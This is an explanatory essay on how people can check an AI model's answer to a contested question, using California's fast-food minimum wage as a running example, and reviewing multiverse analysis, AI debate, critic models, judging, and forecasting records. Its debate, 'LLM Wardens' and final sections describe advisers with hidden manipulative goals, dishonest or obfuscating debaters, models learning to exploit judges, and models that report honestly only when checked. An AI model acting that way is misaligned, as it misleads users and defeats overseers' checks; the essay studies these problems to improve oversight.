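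Miao and colleagues interpret the excess of extreme results as consistent with substantial selective reporting, but there are reasons to doubt this. Breznau and colleagues had required teams to submit their analysis plans before running their models, and had promised them authorship whatever they found. About a fifth of the human estimates also came from types of statistical model that the agents never used, so people may have got unusual results simply because they analysed the data differently.

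### Who chooses the paths

An m-value depends on the collection of paths behind it, which can vary greatly between AI agents. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) asked 150 Claude agents to measure trends in the trading of a large US stock fund. The median answer was that trading volume grew by about 5.8 percent a year. Most of these agents measured volume in dollars, while those that counted shares typically found a decline of 4.6 percent. When Gao and Xiao gave the same task to 35 OpenAI agents, 34 counted shares. The other used dollars and got 5.8 percent, so only one OpenAI agent reached the typical Claude result.

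Agents can also overlook an approach altogether. All 150 Claude agents estimated a trend with the same basic regression method. None calculated relative changes from one period to the next, whereas 58 percent of human teams in an earlier study had done so. The wording of the task may have encouraged the agents' choice. Written reviews by other AI agents left the spread of results almost unchanged. Many agents switched methods after seeing five highly rated reports, but Gao and Xiao attribute this largely to imitation.

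People who choose which paths to test can disagree just as much, even when each side could say it had checked many reasonable ones. To defend their finding about ideology, Borjas and Breznau ran 883 versions of their analysis and found an effect in 88.2 percent of them, using a lenient test of significance. Auspurg and Brüderl ran 84 versions of their own. According to the blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, only three showed a significant effect: the original analysis and two close variants.

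The statistician could reduce this problem by choosing the paths before seeing any results. Gao and Xiao developed a method in which one AI agent lists the possible choices for a published study, another rates each option as valid, questionable or invalid, and a third runs the resulting combinations. In one of the ten studies they examined, the published conclusion held in 58 percent of the combinations that used the original definition of the outcome, and in 2 percent of those that used an alternative. This breakdown may be more useful to the owner than an m-value because it identifies the choice that the conclusion depends on. The method typically cost about $56 per study.

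*An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) applies the same principle to 324 finance papers and also prevents its agents from reading published critiques of those papers. These precautions stop an agent from picking paths because of their results, but they can't guarantee that its list of paths is complete. Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026) warn in *ForkSCOPE* that fixed lists can miss choices nobody anticipated and so make results look more certain than they are.

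A longer list of paths is not always better. *Agentic Path Maps* (2026) points out that many poorly justified alternatives can hide a real effect, and that no collection of paths is the "correct" one. In the invented example with 1,000 paths, changing the list can change the one-sided m-value even though the data and the model's answer stay the same. Suppose 600 of the paths compare California with regions where fast-food employment was already following a different trend. If the statistician rejects those 600 and all 20 extreme results are among the remaining 400, the m-value rises from 0.02 to 0.05. If the statistician instead adds 1,000 weak variations that all find small losses, it falls from 0.02 to 0.01.

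### When the unusual path is right

A low m-value would not make the reported result wrong, even if everyone agreed on the collection. Suppose 950 of the 1,000 paths make the same mistaken assumption about the comparison regions, and only 50 correct it. If the 50 corrected paths give the most extreme results, they will all have low m-values, while a path with the mistake could have an m-value close to 1. The same can happen when few analysts have adopted a new, better method, or when AI agents have all learned the same older convention. Borjas and Breznau make this point about the human teams, whose unconventional designs may have been closer to the truth than the conventional ones their peers preferred.

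A low m-value gives the owner a reason to ask why the model chose that path. "It gave the clearest result" would be a bad answer. A better one would be that fast-food employment in the usual comparison regions had been growing faster than in California for years before the law, while the regions the model chose had closely matched California. The statistician can check those trends in the data, but it takes judgement to say whether they would have continued without the law. An economist who prefers the usual regions may have a good reply.

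## Fourth check: a second AI arguing the other side

An economist might have a good objection to the model's choice of comparison regions, but the restaurant owner doesn't know what it is. A second AI model may be able to supply it. As Leike observed about bugs in code, confirming a flaw that somebody else has pointed out is much easier than finding it yourself.

Debate turns this observation into a procedure in which two models argue for opposing answers before a judge who knows less than they do. Each model has a reason to expose the flaws in the other's case. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer that may be wrong and the judge questions the model. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as the judge in a consultancy.

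### A debate about California

Suppose the owner has two copies of a model debate whether California's $20 minimum wage eliminated more than 1 percent of fast-food jobs. The debate is invented, but the two estimates in it come from Dube's study.

The model arguing for "more than 1 percent" compares fast-food employment in California and other areas before and after the law, and reports a loss of 1.3 percent. Its opponent replies that employment was already growing more slowly in California, and that weighting the other areas to match California's history reduces the loss to 0.3 percent. The first model answers that the growth rates had been the same, so there was nothing to correct.

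The two models' answers now differ on a fact the owner can look up. Suppose government figures show that fast-food jobs had been growing by 2.0 percent a year in California and 2.5 percent a year in the other areas. Over two years, that gap alone would make California seem to have lost about 1 percent of its jobs, which is the whole difference between the two estimates. The owner, who knew nothing about comparison groups an hour earlier, can now see that the first model's answer was false.

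In a consultancy with the first model, the owner could have asked about earlier growth rates, but only by already knowing that they mattered.

The first model could still accept the figures and argue that California's growth would have caught up without the law. No published figure can settle that, so the owner would have to go by which model sounded more sensible.

### Why the honest side should win

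Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018). They argued that it is harder to tell a convincing lie than to refute one, as long as someone capable is trying to refute it.

Suppose a model's answer rests on ten claims, each of those rests on ten smaller claims, and so on for four levels. The bottom level has 10,000 claims, too many for a person to check. In a debate, a second AI disputes one of the first ten claims, the model defends it with ten smaller ones, and the second AI picks one of those to dispute. After four choices they reach a single claim that the judge can check.

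If the answer is false, and the ten claims together would have proved it, at least one of the ten must be false. An opponent who knows which one can dispute it, then dispute a false claim beneath it, and so on until they reach a claim the judge can see is false. If the answer is true, the model can defend it using only true claims, so whichever claims the opponent disputes, the last one will be true. If both sides argue as well as possible, the honest side wins and the judge checks one claim instead of 10,000.

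In the theory of computation, a judge with limited time can settle the questions in a class called PSPACE by watching two perfect debaters. Computer scientists believe this class is much larger than NP, the class of questions the same judge can settle by reading one written proof.

The argument holds only if the question breaks down into claims the judge can check and the debaters can tell which claims are false. The judge must also be right about the final claim and about whether each set of smaller claims would prove the larger one. The first condition is already hard to meet in the minimum-wage debate, because one of its smallest claims is about what would have happened in California without the law.

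### Stories the judge could not read

The best-known early experiments used multiple-choice questions about short stories. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael and colleagues, 2023), the human debaters could read the story, while the judges saw only the arguments and selected quotations. The judges were right 84 percent of the time after a debate and 74 percent after a consultancy, in which a single consultant argued for an answer that was wrong half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* attributes many of the judges' errors to consultants who obscured the relevant evidence.

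In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues (2024) had AI models debate the answers to questions about stories. Human judges were right 88 percent of the time after a debate, compared with 60 percent when they had neither the story nor any help. For weaker AI judges, the figures were 76 and 48 percent. Making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate, which suggests that persuasive skill helped the debater defending the true answer more than it helped the opponent.

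But a debater who quotes the decisive sentence gives the judge information the judge could not otherwise get. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) also tested debate on mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images, with AI models as judges. Debate again beat consultancy when the researchers chose the consultant's side at random, but on questions where the judge could see everything the debaters saw, it did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

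If the owner has never heard of Dube's study, a debater who quotes it would probably help a lot. The debate would probably help less with deciding how much weight the study deserves, because that is more like the problems on which Kenton and colleagues found mixed results.

### Judges who start with the wrong view

Unlike the owner and the organiser, people judging questions about an unfamiliar story have little reason to prefer one answer. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people in the United States with firm views on Covid-19. Half held mainstream views, and half were sceptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks didn't work.

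The participants judged whether specific claims were true, such as that homemade cloth masks block fewer viral particles than surgical ones. Experts had already checked the claims against scientific papers. GPT-4o played both debaters in some sessions and, in others, a consultant who argued for the truth about half the time. The model could cite both reliable sources and sources of misinformation. Each session had three rounds, and the judge could ask questions.

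Accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 percent across 448 debates but slipped from 61.4 to 60.0 percent across 448 consultancies. Sceptics' accuracy rose from 62.0 to 69.0 percent with debate and from 59.3 to 64.3 percent with consultancy. The paper's abstract reports that debate produced a 4.7-point gain for sceptics, but that figure is the difference between their final accuracy after debate and after consultancy, and a difference of that size could easily be chance.

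These sceptics began almost as accurate as the mainstream group, so being sceptical in general did not mean being wrong about the particular claim. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, chose topics where a wrong general view was more likely to lead to wrong answers. They first asked people about a little-known development, for instance whether supersonic passenger aircraft had ever existed. Then they asked about a related detail, such as whether American policy in the 1970s had restricted an existing market or only funded exploratory research. Each person answered, then either read one debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or questioned a single copy, and then answered again.

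Debate raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, while consultancy changed it little, from 51.3 to 48.8 percent. Among people with the wrong general view, accuracy rose from 20.0 to 44.4 percent after debate and fell from 37.5 to 34.4 percent after consultancy.

The rise from 20.0 to 44.4 percent is the most encouraging result for someone who starts out wrong, but it is weak evidence, and it still left these judges less accurate than random guessing. The group had only 45 people, and the change was not statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests. People who are guessing often change their answer the second time, so a group that starts at 20 percent will tend to drift towards 50 percent even if the debate does nothing.

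Changes in overall accuracy also combine the effects of correcting people who are wrong and misleading people who are right. The published figures from the two experiments are detailed enough to separate the two effects.

| Judges | Wrong answers corrected: debate | Wrong answers corrected: consultancy | Right answers overturned: debate | Right answers overturned: consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
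| Rahman and colleagues, mainstream view | 43% | 42% | 13% | 36% |
| Rahman and colleagues, sceptical view | 46% | 49% | 17% | 25% |
| Carro and colleagues, right general view | 33% | 53% | 7% | 38% |
| Carro and colleagues, wrong general view | 36% | 30% | 22% | 58% |

Debate's advantage over consultancy came almost entirely from protecting judges' correct answers, and it was not clearly better at correcting wrong ones. Some of the percentages for the technology questions are based on very few judges (the 22 percent is two out of nine), but the pattern appears in both experiments. It also makes sense, because judges on the Covid questions gave up a correct answer about half the time when a consultant argued against it, whereas in a debate another model defended that answer.

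If the owner starts with the wrong view, a debate may have slightly less than an even chance of changing it. The chance is probably lower if the owner is sure. Among judges who started with the wrong view about Covid, debate corrected 62 percent of those who were less than 40 percent confident and 33 percent of those who were more than 70 percent confident. Consultancy corrected 42 percent of the more confident group, but the difference between it and debate could be due to chance.

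Rahman and colleagues also gave debate two advantages. First, they chose the 51 debate judges from the 68 people who had already done consultancies, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully, so the debate judges were more careful than average and had practised. Second, the consultant was wrong about half the time. Judges were right in 84 percent of sessions when the consultant argued for the truth and in 37 percent when it argued for a falsehood. If they reacted the same way to a more reliable consultant, consultancy would lead to more right answers than debate once the consultant was right more than about 70 percent of the time. With a consultant that was right 90 percent of the time, judges would be right about 79 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent after debate.

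A second model is most useful when the first is fairly likely to be wrong. The owner may do better to accept one good model's answer on simple facts about California's law, but nobody knows how often such models are right about the number of jobs lost.

Consultancy also made people overconfident. In the technology experiment, average confidence rose from 57 to 73 percent after a consultancy, but accuracy did not improve. After a debate, confidence rose from 58 to 68 percent, and accuracy improved too. When Carro and colleagues had people read a debate and then answer a question about a different detail of the same topic, 58.4 percent were right, which was not clearly better than chance. An owner who changes their mind about fast-food jobs after a debate may not apply what they learned to the next question about wages.

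### When neither side can find the error

A dishonest debater can sometimes build a false argument so large that nobody, including the debater, can find the mistake in it. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) uses an example from Barnes about prime numbers, which have no factors except 1 and themselves.

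Suppose a debater falsely claims that an enormous number is prime. It divides the possible factors into 1,000 ranges and makes a separate claim that each one contains no factor. Its opponent can run a quick test that shows the number isn't prime but doesn't reveal the factors, and finding them could take an impractical amount of computation. So the opponent knows that at least one of the 1,000 claims is false but can't tell which. If only one is false, a random challenge will miss it 999 times out of 1,000, and the judge will see the false argument survive.

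An estimate of job losses could have the same structure. A model might combine 200 small adjustments for things like seasonal hiring, restaurant closures and wage laws elsewhere. Its opponent may have good reason to think the total is wrong without being able to identify the bad adjustment. The owner can't reject all long arguments, because an honest analysis might need 200 adjustments too.

In prover-estimator debate, the opponent no longer has to find the false claim. One model, the prover, breaks its answer into smaller claims, and its opponent, the estimator, gives each claim a probability of being true. If one of the 200 adjustments is wrong and nobody can tell which, the estimator can give each a 99.5 percent probability of being right. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 200 are right is only 37 percent, so the judge learns that the argument is doubtful. The prover can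 challenge a probability, but it doesn't know which claims deserve a different one.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that under certain conditions an honest debater can win this game without needing much more computing power than its opponent. One condition is that the argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities do not change the conclusion. But if the estimator had given each of the 200 adjustments a probability of 99.9 percent instead of 99.5, the chance that all were right would have been 82 percent instead of 37. Few people could defend choosing 99.9 percent over 99.5, or the reverse, for an adjustment to employment data.

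### Errors that judges share

The theory also assumes that the judge always gets the final claim right. A judge who would be wrong about only one small claim in 1,000 would still be wrong about ten or so of the 10,000 at the bottom of the earlier argument, and a dishonest debater who knows the judge's habits can steer towards one of them. For instance, a debater might steer the restaurant owner towards the claim that higher costs always force employers to cut staff, which the owner will accept without looking at any figures.

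Carro and colleagues cite theoretical work by Voudouris, Witte and Akata showing that systematic errors of this kind can let the dishonest side win. The danger is greater if developers train models on a judge's verdicts, as they do in approval training. The evidence from training is mixed. Carro and colleagues report that when Wells and colleagues (2026) trained debaters with a weaker AI judge, the debaters got better at mathematics but also learned to exploit the judge. Kenton and colleagues (2026) found that training through debate reduced exploitation compared with standard training on an AI model's ratings.

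More judges help if they make different errors. If three judges are each right 60 percent of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote will be right 64.8 percent of the time. If they all make the same errors, the vote will still be right only 60 percent of the time. A jury of restaurant owners would probably make mostly the same errors.

In the technology experiment, Carro and colleagues grouped human judges who had read the same debate into threes and counted their votes. The majority was right in 43.1 percent of groups before the debate and 62.5 percent after it. Weighting the votes by confidence raised the after-debate figure to 65.3 percent. Talking the debate over in small groups didn't help, as accuracy was 63.0 percent before the discussion and 62.2 percent after it.

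Panels made from copies of one AI model did worse. When one copy had the right answer and the other two were wrong, it gave up the right answer during discussion 25.8 percent of the time, while a single wrong copy switched to the right answer 17.7 percent of the time. Discussion helped panels of seven judges drawn from different models, raising their accuracy from 58.3 to 64.3 percent. But these judges also had different invented backgrounds, so it isn't clear which difference helped.

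Debaters can share errors too. Both experiments on people's prior views used two copies of the same model, and neither copy will point out a fact the model lacks or an assumption it always makes. Using models from different companies should help a little, but companies train them on much of the same text and often in similar ways. Most of the models Lee and colleagues tested on economics were weaker on the same kind of result. If two models agree early in a debate that a study is sound, their agreement is weaker evidence for the owner than it seems.

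### One critic instead of a debate

A full debate may be longer than necessary. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one AI model solved programming problems or visual logic puzzles, a second criticised its answers, and a weaker model judged whether each answer was correct.

They also removed a weakness of earlier experiments, in which researchers often made a model defend an answer it would not have chosen. Here the first model argued for its own answer, and the critic could agree or disagree with it. In the consultancies, the first model defended its own answer without a critic. (*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) goes further and proposes that two models should try to resolve their disagreement together instead of defending fixed sides.)

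The critic helped in three of five pairings of models. In those three, judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often than in consultancy and rejected right answers about as often. A single independent critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference.

In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judge also checked answers much less often when there was a critic, and tended to summarise the criticism instead of testing it. With only five pairings, Elasky and colleagues cannot say which of these problems mattered more, or whether the results extend to subjects without automatic checks.

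The owner could quickly confirm a critic's remark that an answer leaves out Dube's study, but would have to trust the critic's claim that a comparison group is unsuitable.

A critic can also watch a conversation as it happens. Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Wardens*, gave 120 people decisions to make with an AI adviser, such as which of three funds to invest in. Some advisers had a hidden goal, such as selling a fund with high fees. These advisers succeeded 65.4 percent of the time, but only 30.4 percent of the time when a second model privately warned people about manipulation. The second model was weaker than the adviser and couldn't see its private reasoning.

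The warnings also reduced the success of honest advisers by 8.6 percentage points, partly because the critic flagged ordinary discussion of trade-offs as manipulation. If following an adviser with a hidden goal is as harmful as rejecting an honest one, the critic does more good than harm only when more than about 20 percent of advisers have a hidden goal. This estimate may overstate the critic's harm, because some people who heeded a needless warning chose a more cautious way to do the task, such as sharing one file instead of a whole folder.

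### AI models as judges

People are too slow and expensive to judge every debate a developer might want to use in training, so an AI model would often have to be the judge. Rahman and colleagues found that GPT-4o judged 69.8 percent of the Covid claims correctly after a debate, nearly the same share as the human judges. When they gave it the backgrounds and beliefs of their participants, it judged 78.5 percent correctly.

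Carro and colleagues got less consistent results. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, though that drop could be due to chance. When the researchers instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold the wrong general view, its accuracy fell from 13 to 8 percent after debate but rose from 11 to 21 percent after consultancy. Gemini 2.5 Pro, given the same instruction, improved from 4 to 20 percent after debate. The instruction was both to answer from the assigned view and to revise it if the arguments were strong enough, so these figures may partly reflect how each model interpreted its role.

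All of those questions had known answers, but *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could judge work that has no answer key. An AI model wrote proposals for AI safety research, and experienced researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and scored them again. The test consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which researchers who were strongly confident in their scores rated one proposal clearly higher than the other.

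The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60 percent of the pairs, compared with an estimated 77 percent for other human experts. Most models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, which are among the best on general tests of AI agents, scored close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. With so few pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so even Fable 5's result is only weak evidence that it did better than chance.

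Commenters on *TASTE* objected that neither side had made much effort. By one estimate, the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, while Fable 5 wrote little and could not search the web. The researchers had also discussed the proposals with one another, which the models could not do. Because the test measures agreement with experts, a model would lose points for spotting a real flaw that the experts had missed.

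Models do much better when experiments can show who is right. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models designed a series of AI experiments, and another model ran each one and reported the result. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human experts' scores with less than half the computing power. A judge of the minimum-wage debate would have no such results to learn from, and would be closer to the position of the models in *TASTE*.

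## Fifth check: the model's record on questions with known answers

Nobody can run an experiment to settle how many jobs California's wage law eliminated. But the model that gave the restaurant owner an estimate has answered many other questions, and some of those answers have since proved right or wrong. The owner can consider how often the model was right on those questions when deciding whether to trust its estimate.

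Goldman thought a track record like this might be a novice's best evidence. To use one, the owner needs questions whose correct answers the model could not have known when it responded, and a count of how often it was right. The owner must then decide how much weight to give that count when judging the model's response to a question whose answer will never be known.

### How people respond to a record

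Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether people adjust to an adviser's record. Participants answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and typically got about half right. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, which argued for an answer the researchers had assigned, and they could change their own answer afterwards. The adviser was right on all, half or none of the first four questions. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched to its answer.

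Participants learned the correct answer after each conversation in the first experiment but not in the second. The third experiment assigned this feedback at random and made the adviser's task harder. Its final question was one the participant had answered correctly, with 95 percent confidence on average, so the adviser had to argue for the wrong answer. The fourth experiment compared an AI adviser with other participants in the same role.

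| Experiment | Feedback | Adviser had always been right | Right half the time | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI adviser, participant unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2. AI adviser, participant unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3. AI adviser, participant sure and correct | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3. AI adviser, participant sure and correct | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| 4. AI adviser, participant usually sure | Yes | 90% | 55% | not tested |
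| 4. Human adviser, participant usually sure | Yes | 51% | 45% | not tested |

The percentages show how many participants adopted the adviser's final answer. With feedback, they followed a helpful adviser more than an unhelpful one. Without it, they followed an adviser that had been wrong four times out of four about as readily as one that had been right. (In the third experiment they followed the bad adviser slightly more, but that difference could easily be chance.)

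Both groups in the second experiment followed their adviser about equally often, but in a survey at the end, people with the never-right adviser said it had been wrong more often than people with the always-right adviser did. In the first experiment, people couldn't tell, even with feedback, whether a bad adviser was making honest mistakes or following instructions to mislead them.

People trusted the AI from the start. In the first conversation of the fourth experiment, it won over 83 percent of the people who disagreed with it, compared with 50 percent for human advisers. Across all conversations, including those where the adviser agreed with the participant, the figures were 83 percent for the AI and 65 percent for human advisers. A perfect record also helped the AI much more than it helped human advisers. Jones and colleagues suggest that the human advisers often couldn't explain even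 a correct answer well, and so got less credit for it.

The third experiment also shows that a good record can mislead. The adviser that had been right four times was wrong on the fifth question, and 67 percent of participants gave up a correct answer they had been almost sure of. It was reasonable to trust the adviser after the first four questions, but the researchers had changed its instructions for the last one. The same model, GPT-4.5, produced both the perfect records and the ones with every answer wrong, under different instructions. A record therefore applies only to a model with the instructions it was given, and the owner may be using the model inside an app whose maker has added other instructions.

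Feedback would matter less if people could tell a true argument from a false one. Jones and colleagues pooled the conversations in which the adviser's record could not have explained the result, and found that AI advisers persuaded 81 percent of people when right and 71 percent when wrong. The gap was about 1 percentage point for people who were 50 percent confident in their own answer and about 17 points for those who were 90 percent confident. In the fourth experiment, the gap was larger for human advisers, who succeeded 65 percent of the time with true answers and 33 percent with false ones. GPT-5 succeeded 78 percent of the time with true answers and 63 percent with false ones, a difference that just missed statistical significance.

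So people resist false arguments best when they are already sure of the truth. But 45 percent of the answers participants gave with at least 90 percent confidence were wrong. Similarly, the owner and the organiser are both sure about the minimum wage, but at least one is wrong.

The first three experiments used students at one American university, and each participant had only five short conversations with the adviser. Nobody earned money for being right, and none of the questions was political. People might be more careful with a decision about their own business, but they also wouldn't get the instant, undisputed feedback that made the adviser's record useful.

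### How long a record has to be

Suppose the owner starts with no idea whether a model is right on 80 percent of yes-or-no questions or only 60 percent. A right answer is 1.33 times as likely (0.8/0.6) if the model's accuracy is 80 percent rather than 60 percent, and a wrong answer is half as likely (0.2/0.4).

If the model really is the better one, five questions will typically bring four right answers and one wrong one. These multiply the odds in its favour by 1.33⁴ × 0.5, or about 1.58. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 takes about six and a half such sets, which is about 33 questions. The same calculation in one line is:

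n = ln 20 / (0.8 × ln(0.8/0.6) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.4)) = 2.996 / 0.0915 ≈ 33

The 33 is an average. After exactly 33 questions, an 80 percent source will have odds of at least 20 to 1 only about half the time. Some participants saw only four answers, all of them right, which gives odds of about 3 to 1. The number of questions needed grows quickly as the sources become more alike. Telling a source that is right 75 percent of the time from one that is right 70 percent of the time takes about 490 questions.

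All this assumes that the questions are independent. If 33 forecasts about restaurant jobs all depend on whether there is a recession, they are closer to one forecast than to 33.

### Scored forecasts

Forecasts of public events are the easiest way to build a long record, because the answers are unknown at first and later become public. Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs tournaments in which AI systems ("bots") compete with professional human forecasters. In spring 2026 it launched a new question for the bots every two hours and closed each one after 90 minutes. The professionals also answered 99 of these questions, and the bots could not see the professionals' forecasts. One question was what the average price of gasoline in the United States would be in April.

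The answers are probabilities, so the score has to depend on more than whether they fall on the right side of 50 percent. If an event happens, the bots' head-to-head score is 100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability). Suppose the bots give it 80 percent and the professionals 70 percent. The bots gain 13.4 points if it happens. If it doesn't, the formula uses the probabilities of "no", and the bots lose 40.5 points, since 100 × ln(0.2/0.3) is −40.5.

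A forecaster does best under this rule by stating its actual estimate. A model that estimates a 70 percent chance of an event but says 90 percent because the user is hoping for it lowers its expected score by 15.4 points. Approval training does not penalize this exaggeration when graders never learn the outcome.

The best bots now roughly match the professionals. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of the ten best bots trailed a team of ten professionals by 20.03 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, 1.25 in spring 2026 and 0.26 in summer 2026. The last gap is far too small to distinguish from chance. Professionals still took the top four places in the individual rankings. AI systems took first, second and fifth place in another Metaculus contest, the seasonal Metaculus Cup, in September, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence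 now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* drew a similar conclusion in July from its own test, which compares AI with people who have outstanding forecasting records. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes this conclusion. Good Judgment is the superforecasters' own firm, so it has a commercial reason to disagree, and it concedes that its experience of AI in client work is a small sample. But it also raises a relevant objection, that an AI anchored to betting markets moves whenever the market does, even when the market is overreacting.

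A model could earn a respectable record by copying market prices, with little understanding of its own. It couldn't do that if asked how many jobs were lost to a wage law, because no market has a price for that.

Even a careful tournament leaves a lot of uncertainty. The 95 percent interval for the spring result ran from a loss of 4.87 points for the bots to a gain of 2.37 points. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, written by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, describes the recent tournament successes as closer to exhibition results than to strict head-to-head comparisons.

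The owner should also check that the record belongs to the model that gave the answer. The winning bots tend to be specialised systems that combine several models with news searches and other tools. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* puts ordinary models such as ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind them.

### From events to effects

A model can forecast fast-food employment well without any information about wage laws. If it predicts that each state's employment will keep growing at last year's rate, it will be close in most states in most years. That record would not show whether it can estimate a wage law's effect.

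Medicine has the same problem, since a model may be able to predict how patients with some disease usually fare but not whether a drug helps them. *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?* (2026) therefore scored predictions for 7,207 registered trials against a reference that ignored the treatment. Language models did better than the reference, but the paper calls their score of 0.20 modest. The models' 90 percent intervals contained the true result only 58 to 70 percent of the time. The paper warns against quoting a model's plain accuracy as a reason to run a smaller trial.

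Trials suit this purpose because they assign the treatment at random, so the untreated group shows what would have happened without it. Economists cannot observe that for California. Somebody could build a similar record for social policy from trials that have not yet reported their results, such as trials of job training, cash payments or tax credits. They would ask the model to predict the size of each effect, then compare its predictions with ones that ignored the policy.

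Published studies of wage laws would make a worse test because their estimates can differ even for the same law. A model that predicted the estimate of Clemens and colleagues would have missed Dube's. Its score would measure how well it predicts economists' estimates rather than the law's effects.

Waiting for results is slow, so developers also test forecasting bots on events that have already happened, giving them snapshots of older data, as the Hindustan Times describes. This works only if the model learned nothing from after the snapshot. A model trained on newspapers from 2024 may already know what happened that year, so hiding them during the test does little to measure its forecasting.

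Policy questions are also harder than most tournament questions because they are conditional, such as "How many fast-food jobs will the state have next year if it raises its minimum wage to $20?" According to Astral Codex Ten, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year ago and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones, apparently because they didn't fully grasp the idea of a conditional. Researchers there expect gradual improvement and are preparing a new test. Until its results are available, a good tournament record is weak evidence that a model forecasts well on conditional questions.

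A correct conditional forecast can still give the wrong idea of a policy's effect. If legislators tend to raise the minimum wage when business is booming, the states that raise it will gain jobs whatever effect the law has. A model can reduce this problem by comparing booming states that raise the wage with booming states that don't, and by doing the same for other influences. Ten yes-or-no influences give 1,024 combinations, which a model can work through far more easily than a person can.

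To test whether models can do this well, the Institute is using Freeciv, a free clone of the strategy game Civilization. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and replay it many times to measure the decision's effect. They can at least use the game to test whether a model that forecasts events well also gets causes right, though the effects of a real wage law may be harder to predict than those of a decision in a game.

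### Training models on what can be checked

Developers can use a model's record to train it as well as to judge it. In *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to*, Clymer proposes training a model to handle evidence well on questions about which graders have no strong views, in the hope that it will keep doing so on questions that people can't grade. Clymer compares the graders to sweepers in curling, who nudge the stone but don't place it on the target.

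Developers would train several agents under slightly different conditions and use them as a panel of advisers. To answer an important question, the agents would do the equivalent of many months of human research, debate the results and report a combined answer. They would also watch one another for signs of dishonesty and tell people about problems they couldn't fix.

Clymer's standard is that people should reach better conclusions with the agents than without them. This is reasonable, and it answers the complaint that every grader has some bias. But a group of agents helps only if its members make different errors.

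Critics in the comments thought the proposal underrated the danger of work that looks good but is subtly bad. One said that finding the errors in a model's mathematics already took longer than doing the work from scratch. Clymer replied that training would teach agents to find such errors too, to the extent that people could identify them. For errors that people can't identify, the plan depends entirely on the habit learned in training carrying over. Clymer accepts that the plan fails if the agents are badly misaligned to begin with, and asks developers to rule that out by other means.

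Hubinger asks how human science handles this problem. Scientists have repeatedly reached truths that nobody could verify when they started, so science must have some way of rewarding good answers before the correct ones are known. Hubinger mentions experiments and practical results, which correspond to training a model on outcomes. Hubinger has less trust in peer review, which corresponds to training on a grader's opinion, because researchers across whole fields have learned to get published by trying analyses until one comes out significant.

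Hubinger is more hopeful about markets. An investor can reward an idea long before anyone knows whether it works, because the investor expects to profit if it does. In the AI version, developers would train one model to make accurate forecasts and then reward a second model for ideas that change them. Suppose the forecaster gives a 40 percent chance that fast-food employment in some state will fall next year. The second model supplies the fact that hiring there has already slowed, and the forecast rises to 60 percent. If employment falls, the change improves the forecaster's score by 100 × ln(0.6/0.4), or 40.5 points.

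The second model gets its reward before the outcome is known, but persuading the forecaster is worth rewarding only because the forecaster is regularly corrected against actual outcomes. Nobody ever observes how many jobs a law eliminated, so on that question the second model would go back to saying whatever persuades its audience. Correcting the forecaster on a few testable claims might keep it accurate on related claims that nobody can test, but this is only a hypothesis so far.

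Hubinger also credits scientists who care about a problem, work on it for years and share their results, whether or not they succeed. Much of science may depend on such people. If so, the outcome signals and markets work as well as they do partly because many participants were already honest. We can't assume that a model is honest.

### When the model can tell what will be checked

One model might always report what the evidence supports, while another does so only when somebody might find out if it didn't, and otherwise pleases the reader. Their records on questions with known answers will be identical. Thirty-three questions can distinguish a good source from a mediocre one, but even 33,000 questions with known answers would not distinguish these two models, because each question is equally likely to go well for either model and so leaves the odds between them unchanged.

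A developer could try to hide from the model which questions will be checked. One of Clymer's critics doubts that this is practical, because the model would have to know too little to tell original research from work that people can already evaluate. Restricting its knowledge that severely might make it useless as a researcher. Any model that knows enough economics to help the owner also knows that nobody has observed a California without the wage law.

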